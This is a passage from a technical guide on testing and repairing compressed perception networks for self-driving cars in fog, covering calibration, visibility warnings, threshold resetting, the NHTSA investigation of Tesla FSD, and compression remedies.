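| Original model | 44 | 66 |
| Compressed model | 46 | 88 |

Compression increases the number of routes with a collision by 2 in clear conditions and by 22 in fog, so the clear-weather test underestimates the increase in fog by 20 routes. Suppose that in fog only the compressed model has a collision on 34 routes, and only the original does on 12. McNemar's test gives (34 − 12)²/46 = 10.5, and a value at least this large would occur by chance in about 1 in 800 tests. Resampling whole routes gives a confidence interval for the 20-route difference between fog and clear conditions.

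The original and compressed models need the same starting positions, traffic settings and fog, but their runs will still diverge after the first different action because the surrounding traffic reacts. Testers should therefore repeat each route with several random seeds, and compare repeated runs of the original model to see how many routes turn out differently by chance. If perception and planning are separate programs, testers should replace only the perception network.

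The benchmark's software can hide differences between models. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, which could mask steering errors caused by compression. The paper also found that the comfort score mostly measures how long the car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. A compressed model that kept stopping for nonexistent obstacles would therefore get a high comfort score.

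A model that drives slowly or stops unnecessarily might collide less, so testers should record speed and unnecessary stops along with collisions. They should also use the same scoring rules for both models. One version of the rules penalizes slow driving within the driving score, and another reports it separately. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* gives an example in which this choice changed the same model's driving score from 65.9 to 73.9.

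The test should include the delay of the vehicle's computer, because the reason for compressing the network is to make it faster. CARLA can pause the simulated world while a network computes, which hides differences in speed between models. Testers can measure each model's delay on the vehicle's computer and delay its outputs in the simulator by the same amount. At 50 km/h, a compressed model that produces its output 50 ms sooner gives the car 0.7 m more to brake. That may make up for a slightly late detection, but not for a missed pedestrian.

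## Testing confidence scores and warnings of poor visibility

Some fog is too thick for any camera network, compressed or not. A vehicle can still avoid a crash if it detects in time that its perception has become unreliable and then slows down, stops or hands control to a driver. One signal it can use is the confidence score that the perception network attaches to each object. Another comes from a separate detector that checks whether the input looks degraded or unlike the training data, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

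A network gives no confidence score to a pedestrian it hasn't detected. An empty road and a road hidden by fog can both produce an empty list of objects. A separate detector can cover this gap because it scores the whole image.

Compression can disrupt both the confidence scores and the visibility warnings. Removing or rounding weights changes the raw scores from which the network computes its confidence. *Multiobjective Evolutionary Pruning of Deep Neural Networks with Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that many OOD detectors use the activations inside the perception network. Pruning that network therefore changes the detectors' input too. An independent detector avoids this problem unless developers compress it as well.

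Compressing the perception model can leave the visibility warning with the wrong threshold, even if the visibility detector is unchanged. Suppose the original model finds pedestrians reliably until visibility drops to 100 m, and the warning comes on at 100 m. If the compressed model starts to miss pedestrians at 150 m, the car gets no warning while visibility is between 150 and 100 m.

### Expected calibration error

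The usual measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. With the answers sorted by confidence into *M* bins, the formula is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc and conf are the share of them that are right and their average confidence, and *n* is the total number of answers. An invented network with 1,000 answers in three bins might give these results:

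| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.33 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.036 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.071, so confidence and accuracy differ by about 7 percentage points on average. If compression lowers accuracy in the highest-confidence bin to 0.75 and changes nothing else, the ECE rises to 0.125.

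The formula measures the size of each gap but not its direction. At an average confidence of 90%, a network that is right 96% of the time has the same gap as one that is right 84% of the time, but only the second is dangerous in a car. Developers should therefore also report whether the top bin is overconfident.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make confidence useful as a warning. A network that gives every answer a confidence of 0.66 and gets 66% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help the car tell a right answer from a wrong one.

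### Confidence after quantization

Quantization can change many answers while barely lowering accuracy, and confidence helps to explain why. In *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), Xia, Ha and colleagues kept the activations of several image classifiers at 8 bits and reduced the weights step by step from 8 bits to 4. Low-confidence answers changed first, and because many of them were already wrong, accuracy fell little. High-confidence answers began to change only at lower precision, and the error rate then rose faster.

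They reason that overconfidence may protect accuracy, because it takes a larger rounding error to change a confident answer. If so, a network that keeps its accuracy after quantization may have been overconfident to begin with. The evidence for this part is weak because it rests mainly on comparing ResNet56 on one dataset with ResNet50 on another, and the two differ in much more than calibration.

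Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, measured calibration after quantization on a much larger scale. They applied 16 quantization methods to 10 vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. With 8-bit weights and activations, nearly 40% of 20,160 test runs had a lower ECE than the FP32 original, so calibration did not improve in most runs.

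Models trained on carefully selected images often became better calibrated after quantization, while the expected calibration error (ECE) of those trained on LAION, a large and noisy collection from the web, rose by 49%. Post-training quantization roughly doubled the ECE when it was applied to the part of the model that processes text, whereas quantization-aware training lowered the ECE by 5% overall.

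Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding noise improves calibration by reducing overconfidence. This explanation is less well established than the improvement itself, because it fits poorly with their finding that the models trained on selected images were underconfident before quantization.

Much of the damage was easy to undo. Bouguerra and colleagues retuned one number that multiplies all the raw scores, using the same 1,000 or so images as for quantization. This works like the temperature τ in distillation. If a network scores an object 3 for "car" and 1 for "truck", with no other classes, its confidence in "car" is 88% at τ = 1 and 79% at τ = 1.5. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so the retuning doesn't affect accuracy.

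After retuning, the quantized models had an average ECE of 1.1%, against 6.9% for the FP32 originals. But the originals kept the scale from their first training and might have improved as much if they had been retuned too. The comparison is therefore good evidence that retuning helps, but it only weakly suggests that quantized models have better confidence scores. A curated set of images also gave better results than a noisy one.

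These calibration results are for familiar kinds of images, and a temperature chosen on clear days may be badly wrong in fog. Mitra and colleagues found that pruning did not affect calibration on corrupted images, but they did not test quantization. Developers should compute the ECE separately for each condition and for both models.

### Compressed detectors of unfamiliar input

Researchers usually score OOD detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Another measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images.

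One design for small computers is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress ordinary images into a short code and rebuild them from it. An unfamiliar image tends to produce an unusual code and a poor reconstruction, and a measure of either can serve as the warning score.

*Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) converted a variational autoencoder (VAE) detector to 8-bit integers. Its performance dropped slightly, but by more than is usual for classifiers. The paper's example of a classifier, Inception V4, went from 80.1% accuracy to 79.5%. Rounding doesn't change a classifier's answer as long as its largest output stays the largest. The VAE's warning score is calculated from the means and variances it outputs, so rounding them changes the score directly.

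Pruning did more harm in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024), where AUROC fell sharply once about 50% of the network was removed. Quantization gave the best results of the compression methods tested, and quantization-aware training beat the uncompressed detector. Dynamically quantizing activations gave better reconstructions than quantization-aware training but a lower AUROC. Testing how well a compressed VAE reconstructs images therefore can't replace testing whether it recognises unfamiliar ones.

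Pruning a perception network can help or hurt detectors that use the network's own outputs. *Average of Pruning* (2023) got its best results with the lottery-ticket method, a form of weight rewinding. Fine-tuning did worse, and removing weights at random reduced detection performance. Diffenderfer and colleagues likewise found that rewinding protected accuracy on corrupted images better than fine-tuning.

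*Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) removed weights and neurons specifically to improve out-of-distribution detection, and lowered FPR95 by more than 5 percentage points compared with the best earlier methods. A developer who prunes for speed will usually remove different parts of the network, and can't assume the same benefit.

Bouguerra and colleagues also report that quantization can improve OOD detection. Like many researchers in this field, they tested whether a model can recognise kinds of object that it wasn't trained on. Driving in fog is a different problem because the objects are familiar but hard to see. A detector could be excellent at noticing unfamiliar objects and still be poor at noticing glare. None of these results can replace a test of the compressed detector on degraded street scenes.

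### Why thresholds have to be set again

A vehicle needs a threshold to turn a confidence score into an action, such as slowing down when the score is below 0.80. Compression can shift the scores so that the old threshold triggers the action too often or too rarely, even if the scores still separate good cases from bad ones fairly well.

Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, trained four networks to tell malignant from benign growths in mammograms, then converted them to INT8. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the AUROC fell only from 0.772 to 0.732, so a malignant case still usually got a higher score than a benign one. But the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold, fell from 61.3 to 23.7 out of 100.

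Accuracy fell much less, from 71.7% to 65.3%. Some of the quantized versions probably classified nearly every growth as benign, which is correct for most growths in such data but useless for finding cancer. The F1 scores after quantization had a standard deviation of 22.1 across three training runs, so the old threshold worked far better in some runs than in others. Kotla and Gomez suggest recalibrating the affected models.

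In a hypothetical example of the same problem, a car's network classifies 1,000 objects in fog. The car relies on every answer with a confidence score above the threshold and treats the others with caution, for example by slowing down.

| | Threshold | Answers relied on | Wrong answers among them | Share wrong | Answers treated with caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.80 | 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 300 |
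| Compressed model | 0.80 | 760 | 57 | 7.5% | 240 |
| Compressed model | 0.90 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 400 |

With the old threshold, the compressed model lets through 57 errors instead of 21. It also causes fewer slowdowns, so the drive would feel smoother and a test driver might think the new model was better. Raising the threshold to 0.90 restores the original error share, but the car then has to be cautious about 400 objects instead of 300. A comparison at the old threshold would not show this drawback of compression.

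Developers should choose the new threshold using labelled images that include bad conditions, and check it on different images. The calibration set used for quantization is a poor choice because the compressed network has already been fitted to it. Developers should repeat the check for each new build, even if its average accuracy hasn't changed.

Labelled images of bad conditions are expensive. Kotla and Gomez propose a check that needs no labels, which measures how similar the output probabilities of the original network and its INT8 version are on the same images. For ResNet-50, the INT8 version was right in 30.1% of cases with a similarity below 0.8, and in 70.8% of the others. Accuracy differed by 30.3 percentage points between the least similar quarter of cases and the rest, compared with 17.4 points between the least confident quarter and the rest. Similarity gave a larger gap than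 confidence for all four networks, though only slightly larger for one.

There are only two answers, and the original and compressed models chose opposite ones in nearly all the low-similarity cases. One model had to be right each time, and for ResNet-50 it was the original in about 70% of these cases. A car can't use this signal if its computer is too small to run the original. But developers can run both models on unlabelled recordings of fog and glare, and have people label the frames where the models disagree most. This won't find cases where both models make the same mistake.

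### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes the car but requires the driver to supervise. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and added a system to detect poor visibility. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether that system fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

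NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 in response to four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also looking at six more incidents that may be related.

NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency learned of further crashes in similar surroundings from Tesla's answers. When it closed the preliminary evaluation, it wrote that in each of these further crashes FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A missing object has no confidence score, so a separate visibility warning matters most in this situation.

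Tesla began work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. It also asked for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and for counts of right and wrong decisions by two versions of the visibility classifier.

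NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the classifiers' thresholds as a result of its "direct photon count" update, which Tesla said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. This question closely resembles the threshold problem after compression. NHTSA also asks about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and about any changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking but may have made real hazards easier to miss.

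The case is relevant here because it concerns the warnings, which any camera-based system needs. NHTSA doesn't mention compression, pruning or quantization in its summaries of the case or in the July letter, and nothing in them indicates that compression contributed to the crashes.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the final stage of an NHTSA investigation. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and false braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). No recall or other outcome appears to have followed by early December 2026.

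### Testing the warnings

Testing warnings requires recorded or simulated drives in which visibility gets worse before the car reaches a hazard, and ordinary drives in which no warning is due. Testers run the original and compressed models on every drive and record missed warnings, false warnings, and the time between each warning and the hazard.

Testers first have to decide how early a warning must come. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 42 m before braking, and the car needs another 55 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². The total is 97 m, or 3.5 seconds at the original speed. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it is 138 m, or 5 seconds. A driver who has stopped watching the road will need longer. Testers should count a warning that comes later than the limit as missed, since it can't prevent the crash.

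Suppose the limit is 5 seconds, and testers use 200 drives with a hazard in poor visibility and 500 drives in clear weather. The results might be:

| | Original model | Compressed model, old threshold | Compressed model, new threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning, of 200 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Warning too late, of 200 | 8 | 23 | 8 |
| Missed warnings in total | 12 | 34 | 13 |
| Clear drives with a false warning, of 500 | 10 | 7 | 25 |
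| Median time from warning to hazard | 7.2 s | 6.1 s | 7.1 s |

Missed warnings nearly triple when the compressed model keeps the old threshold. The median time falls by only about a second and stays above the limit, so testers looking only at the median would not notice the problem. A new threshold, chosen on other drives, brings missed warnings back to about the original level but raises false warnings from 10 to 25. A new threshold could have restored both figures if compression had only shifted the scores, so the extra false warnings suggest that the compressed model is worse at distinguishing bad visibility from good.

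False warnings are also a safety problem, because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds for no reason. In a driverless car, false warnings cause unnecessary braking. Testers should count them per drive or per hour rather than per frame, since a single false warning can last for hundreds of frames.

Many systems wait for several bad frames before warning, to avoid reacting to a single splash of water. Waiting for five frames at 20 frames a second takes 0.25 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 7 m. The test should run the complete warning software, not just the network that produces the score, so that it includes this delay.

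With simulated fog, testers can also lower the visibility gradually on the same clip and record the visibility at which the warning comes on and the visibility at which the model first fails to detect a pedestrian within stopping distance. The warning has to come first, with enough time to brake. Suppose the warning comes on at 140 m with both models, but the original first misses the pedestrian at 100 m and the compressed model at 150 m. The warning system has behaved identically in both runs, but its warning is too late for the compressed model.

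If developers have compressed both the perception network and a separate visibility detector, testers can try all four combinations of the compressed and original versions. Comparing the results shows whether the detector warns too late, the perception network fails earlier, or both.

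## Choosing a compression method and repairing a model that fails

The table lists ways to respond if a compressed model loses more accuracy in fog or noise than the developer can accept. They are in rough order of the engineering time and computing they require.

| Remedy | What it needs | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compress less | Spare memory and time on the vehicle's computer | The model no longer fits or runs too slowly |
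| Use another compression method | A new build, sometimes new training | The new model is weak in a different condition |
| Retrain with degraded images | The training data and examples of bad conditions | The gains stop at the conditions in the examples |
| Add a small correction | Some training images and a short training run | The compressed network has already lost the information |
| Keep sensitive layers at higher precision | A separate test of each layer | Different conditions have different sensitive layers |

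Developers should first check how the original model does on the same images. If it fails just as badly, gentler compression won't help, and the original needs better training.

### Compressing less

A 2024 experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how much pruning somewhat less can help. They trained image classifiers on photographs of office objects from one of three sources (Amazon, a webcam or a good camera), then tested them on photographs from the other two. The table gives the results of pruning filters from ResNet-152, averaged over all combinations of training and test sources.

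| Parameters removed | Accuracy on the familiar version | Accuracy on the other versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| 27% | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| 60% | 92.1% | 69.3% |
| 81% | 89.0% | 41.8% |
| 92% | 78.5% | 20.1% |

With 60% of its parameters removed, the network did slightly better than the original on familiar pictures but 9 points worse on unfamiliar ones. Removing only 27% of them would avoid most of that loss.

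Starting from a smaller network also helps. Shen and colleagues pruned several networks to 4.5 million parameters each. ResNet-18, which lost 60% of its parameters, scored 66.2% on the unfamiliar versions, while ResNet-152, which lost 92%, scored 20.1%.

For quantization, compressing less means using more bits. FP16 is the obvious format to try, since YOLO12 lost almost no accuracy with it and ran at least as fast as with INT8 on the graphics card in that study.

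### Choosing another method

Shen and colleagues conclude that 8-bit post-training quantization holds up best under shift, followed by distillation and then filter pruning. These are the percentage points of accuracy that each method lost on unfamiliar pictures, for classifiers trained on the Amazon photographs, with approximate file sizes in brackets.

| | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
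| 8-bit quantization | 0.4 (21 MB) | 1.8 (23 MB) | 1.2 (58 MB) |
| Distillation into ResNet-18 | 5.2 (43 MB) | 12.6 (43 MB) | 14.5 (43 MB) |
| Filter pruning to the size of ResNet-18 | 17.8 (43 MB) | 13.0 (43 MB) | 37.0 (43 MB) |

Quantization made the networks only about four times smaller. The quantized ResNet-50 file is still about half the size of the pruned and distilled ones, so quantization didn't have an easier job there. It may have had one with ResNet-152, where the pruned and distilled networks are smaller than the quantized one. A developer who needs a tenfold reduction can't get it from 8-bit numbers alone, and Shen and colleagues didn't test fewer bits. They didn't measure speed either, and a quantized ResNet-50 still has to do all of ResNet-50's multiplications.

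Shen and colleagues used validation sets to choose training settings, but the one for camera pictures held only about 50 images, so each image moved the score by 2 points. The accuracies on unfamiliar pictures come from at least 498 images, so losses of 13 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance. Small differences are less reliable. The uncompressed ResNet-18 scored 60.8% on camera pictures in one experiment and 66.9% in another. That gap is bigger than any loss from quantization in the study.

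The case for distillation is weaker than the ranking suggests. An ordinary ResNet-18, trained on the Amazon photographs without a teacher, scored 62.5% on the unfamiliar pictures. The three distilled versions scored 62.9%, 57.8% and 60.4%. Averaged over all six combinations of training and test pictures, distillation changed the small network's accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.5 points. The students evidently gained little of their teachers' robustness, perhaps because they were trained on only one version of the objects. A developer considering distillation should also train the same small network without a teacher and compare the two.

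Pruning may have done badly because Shen and colleagues removed the filters in one step and retrained on at most about 2,600 images. Lottery-ticket-style pruning, which protected robustness on CIFAR-10, removes weights gradually.

INT8 is therefore a sensible first choice, since it takes little effort to try and needs no retraining. But the ranking comes from classifiers tested on images of office objects, and some driving detectors lost far more accuracy at 8 bits than these classifiers did.

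### Retraining with degraded images

In the robust-training experiment by Liebenwein and colleagues, the software applied a randomly chosen corruption to each training image or left the image unaltered. The paper gives the number of corruptions as nine, but its appendix lists eight plus the unaltered image. The eight were two kinds of noise, two of blur, snow, and three digital effects. Seven other corruptions, including Gaussian noise, fog and JPEG compression, appeared only in the tests.

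The table gives the lowest prune potential under any unseen test condition. "Signal" means that the pruning method also considers how strongly each filter responds to sample images.

| Network | Weights, by size | Filters, by size | Filters, by size and signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20 | 72.6% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| ResNet56 | 87.8% | 67.3% | 58.5% |
| ResNet110 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 58.0% |
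| VGG16 | 96.8% | 0% | 63.9% |
| DenseNet22 | 51.8% | 6.6% | 0% |
| WRN16-8 | 96.8% | 24.4% | 57.2% |

Without degraded images in the training data, the lowest value for weight pruning was below 5% for the first four networks, so retraining with them restored much of what the networks had lost. Retraining helped less with filter pruning. A different way of choosing filters took VGG16 from complete failure to 63.9%, so changing the pruning method can matter as much as changing the training data. Nothing worked well for filter pruning on ResNet20 and DenseNet22.

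Cygert and Czyżewski retrained their street-scene detector on images with random changes in colour, brightness and contrast, plus blur and Gaussian noise. In simulated weather, this raised the mAP of the detector with half its filters pruned from 0.105 to 0.243, compared with 0.152 for the unpruned detector with ordinary training.

But the unpruned detector also improves with these images, to 0.258. To see whether augmentation repairs the damage from pruning, we have to compare pruned and unpruned detectors that had the same training. This table gives the mAP lost to pruning in each case. The night images are real ones from EuroCity Persons.

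| | Clean | Blur | Weather | Digital | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of filters, ordinary training | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| 50% of filters, augmented training | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 70% of filters, ordinary training | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| 70% of filters, augmented training | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.038 |

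At 50%, augmentation closed about two thirds of the gap in weather and most of the gap in blur, but hardly any of it at night. The gap under digital corruptions grew slightly. The training included blur and half of the weather group, which in this study consists of snow, fog, brightness and contrast. It did not include the digital corruptions (stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). At 70%, the gap on clean and digitally corrupted images roughly doubled. The smaller network may have lacked the capacity to benefit fully from the augmented images.

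Augmentation is still worth using, because the vehicle needs the highest possible score in bad weather and both detectors improved a lot. But it can reduce accuracy in good conditions. On EuroCity Persons, it lowered the half-pruned detector's daytime mAP from 0.444 to 0.433.

If compression mainly lowers scores on rare classes, developers can reweight the training loss instead of changing the images. Cygert and Czyżewski multiplied the classification loss for each class by $\sqrt{t/f}$, where *f* is the share of images that contain the class and *t* is a constant. A class that appears in 1% of images then gets five times the weight of one that appears in 25%. On clean BDD100K images, this raised the score of the detector with 70% of its filters removed from 0.193 to 0.222 for riders and from 0.150 to 0.179 for motorcycles. The unpruned detector gained less, so the gap between the two shrank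 from 0.063 to 0.038 for riders and from 0.068 to 0.053 for motorcycles.

Retraining on the images where the original and compressed models disagree can fix most of those disagreements but create many new ones. Hu and colleagues tried this in 2022. For the CIFAR-10 classifier ResNet20, 536 test images caused a disagreement between the original and at least one of four quantized versions. After retraining, 100 of these remained, but 380 new ones had appeared. For a ResNet50 that recognises animals in wildlife photographs, only 24 of 469 remained, but 438 new ones had appeared. Checking only the original 469 would have made the repair look almost complete.

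### Designing a small network for bad conditions

Developers can also train a compact network on degraded data from the start, as Han and colleagues did with their lidar detectors. They first made a corrupted copy of every training scan and ran seven existing detectors on both versions. They then scored each pair by how much the combined detections changed:

$$u=\Delta_{\text{confidence}}+\Delta_{\text{box}}+0.5\,\Delta_{\text{unmatched}}$$

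Suppose the detectors find ten cars in the clean scan and eight of them in the corrupted one. If confidence changes by 0.10 on average and the boxes overlap by 85%, the score is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. Each training epoch goes through the scans in order of increasing score, so the most disrupted scans come last. The compact version of PointRCNN has about 30% fewer channels per layer and samples fewer points where the scan is dense.

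With equal training, the compact PointRCNN scores 2.8 points lower than the full-size detector for cars on corrupted KITTI scans and 2.1 points lower on clean ones. It almost matched the full-size detector retrained without the same ordering of scans (64.4 against 64.7 on corrupted scans), but that ordering raised the full-size detector's score to 67.1.

The gain can come with lower accuracy on other classes. Compared with the original SECOND detector, the compact version scored 0.8 points higher for pedestrians on corrupted KITTI scans but 6.1 points lower on clean ones. The method also needs a full training run and seven other detectors. The tests used the same corruptions as the training, so they provide little evidence of how the compact version would handle a new kind of interference.

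### Quantization-aware training

If post-training quantization degrades the network too much, the standard remedy is quantization-aware training, in which each forward pass uses rounded weights and activations. Rounding is a staircase function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so its true gradient can't guide weight updates. Training therefore usually treats the slope as 1 within the quantization range. Some methods also learn the step size of each layer's grid.

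Quantization can preserve accuracy on familiar data and still reduce it on unfamiliar data. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets OOD*, tested this with a ResNet50 classifier on picture collections in several styles, leaving one style out of training each time. "Flat" refers to their method, which looks for flat solutions, much as SAFE does for pruning.

| | Familiar styles | Unfamiliar style |
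| --- | --- | --- |
| DomainNet, original | 62.0% | 41.0% |
| DomainNet, 8-bit | 61.0% | 39.1% |
| DomainNet, 8-bit, flat | 63.4% | 41.3% |
| DomainNet, 4-bit | 61.0% | 39.1% |
| DomainNet, 4-bit, flat | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| PACS, original | 96.4% | 85.3% |
| PACS, 4-bit | 80.4% | 57.4% |
| PACS, 4-bit, flat | 81.3% | 59.4% |

Ordinary quantization-aware training on PACS lowered accuracy by 16 points on familiar styles and 28 on the unfamiliar one. On DomainNet the losses were much smaller, and were the same at 8 bits as at 4. If rounding were the main cause, the loss should have been smaller at 8 bits. The extra training may instead have erased some of the original network's general knowledge. Training the full-precision network for equally long would test this.

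The flat method measures the loss at slightly disturbed weights as well as at the current ones. The two losses often have opposing gradients for the step sizes. Jiang and colleagues therefore track how often the ordinary gradient for each step size changes sign. Once it rarely does, they temporarily ignore that gradient and adjust the step size using only the flatness term. On DomainNet at 8 bits, the resulting model beat the original, though the original had not been trained for flatness. On PACS at 4 bits, the method recovered only 2 of the 28 points lost.

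An earlier study had found that quantization did not harm performance on unfamiliar styles. Jiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the starting network. When they started from one pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, 4-bit accuracy on the paintings in PACS rose from 51.1% to 76.5%. They regard this as leakage because the test styles may no longer be new to the network. That is a fair objection to the benchmark, but the 25-point gain is a good reason for developers to start from a broadly trained network.

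Hu and colleagues judged quantization-aware training more favourably, but they measured how closely a quantized network matches the network it was made from. For ResNet20 in Core ML's 8-bit format, the training reduced the average change in accuracy across clean and corrupted test sets from 0.89 to 0.05 points, but in TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit format it increased the change from 0.20 to 0.77. A quantized network can match its original closely even if both do badly in fog, so developers should compare it with the model they had before any quantization-aware training.

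### Averaging several repaired copies

Another recent method uses pruning to make a network more robust without making it smaller. Chung, An and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, applied it to Fast-BEV, a fast multi-camera detector:

1. In each layer, they mark the 20% of weights with the smallest values.
2. They make three copies of the network and set a different random selection of the marked weights to zero in each.
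3. They train each copy for a few more epochs, during which the zeroed weights can grow back.
4. They average the three copies, weight by weight.

The averaged network is dense and has as many weights as the original. Averaging works only if the copies are similar enough. Chung and colleagues checked their similarity by moving gradually from one copy's weights to another's, and found no drop in accuracy along the way.

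For the smaller of two Fast-BEV models, the method raised mAP from 0.277 to 0.282 on clean images and from 0.190 to 0.197 on average over 17 corrupted versions. The largest mAP gain was in heavy fog, from 0.173 to 0.192. The abstract's "up to 33.8%" refers to the nuScenes detection score, which rose from 0.077 to 0.103 under the strongest noise. Under that noise, mAP rose only from 0.017 to 0.018, so the model missed nearly everything with or without the method.

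A developer could use this method to improve a network before compressing it, since it needs only clean training data and three short training runs. However, Chung and colleagues didn't compress the averaged network. Rounding or pruning could undo gains this small, so the developer would have to compress both the averaged network and the original, then compare them.

### A small correction after quantization

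Retraining a whole network is slow, and a company may not want to change a model that already runs in its vehicles. Recti-Q, the method of Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues, leaves the quantized classifier alone and adds a small trained part at the end:

1. For each image, the frozen network produces a list of features *u*. Its last layer, with weights $W_q$, turns these into a score for each class.
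2. A small matrix *A* condenses the features into *r* numbers, and a second matrix *B* turns those into a correction for each class score. With a fixed scaling factor α, the final scores are

$$z=W_q u+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B A u$$

3. *B* starts at zero, so the network's answers are unchanged at first.
4. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, using 5% of the ImageNet training photographs for five epochs, without any corrupted images. It compares the scores with the correct labels and, optionally, with the outputs of the original model.
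5. The vehicle receives *A* and *B* and doesn't need the original model.

DeiT-small has 384 features and 1,000 classes. With *r* = 64, the correction has 64 × (384 + 1,000) = 88,576 weights and takes up about 0.35 MB, compared with 26 MB for the quantized network. A company could easily send the correction to its vehicles over a mobile connection.

| Network and test images | Points lost to 4-bit quantization | Points gained from the correction |
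| --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-small, changed contrast | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| DeiT-small, Gaussian noise | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| DeiT-small, shot noise | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| DeiT-small, impulse noise | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| DeiT-small, sketches | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| DeiT-tiny, cartoons | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| ResNet50, impulse noise | 0.15 | 7.4 |

The correction recovered almost half of the loss under changed contrast but about a tenth or less under noise. A change in contrast probably shifts the features in a similar way in every image, so one fixed correction can partly reverse it, whereas noise disturbs each image differently. The correction also can't restore information that the earlier layers have lost. At 3 bits, it recovered 2.2 of the roughly 22 points lost.

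The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where ResNet50 gained 7.4 points from the correction despite having lost almost nothing to quantization. The correction can't have been repairing quantization damage, so it must have improved the classifier in some other way. It might do the same for the full-precision DeiT-small, in which case part of the "recovery" in the other rows has nothing to do with quantization either. Training the same correction on the full-precision models would settle this, but Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues didn't do that.

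Their choice of settings may also make the method look slightly better than it is. They tried three strengths for the comparison with the original model's outputs, and the headline figure for all four PACS results is the best of the three. On sketches, the gain was 1.2 points at the best strength and 0.1 points without the original model's outputs.

Recti-Q has been tested only on classifiers. A detector also predicts box positions, so it would need a second correction for those. Neither correction could recover a pedestrian whose features the quantized network had already lost.

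### Keeping sensitive layers at higher precision

In a mixed-precision network, most layers use 8 or 4 bits and a few stay in FP16. To choose those few, developers can restore one block of layers at a time and run the network on degraded images. Suppose a detector has an mAP in fog of 0.300 in FP16 and 0.260 in INT8:

| Block restored to FP16 | mAP in fog | Extra time per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
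| First | 0.272 | 0.2 ms |
| Middle | 0.263 | 1.1 ms |
| Last | 0.266 | 0.6 ms |
| Output layers | 0.275 | 0.1 ms |

Restoring the first block and the output layers looks best. If their gains were additive, the mAP would be 0.287 with 0.3 ms more latency, but errors in one layer affect the next, so the developer has to measure the combination. The extra conversions between number formats also take time, and how much depends on the chip.

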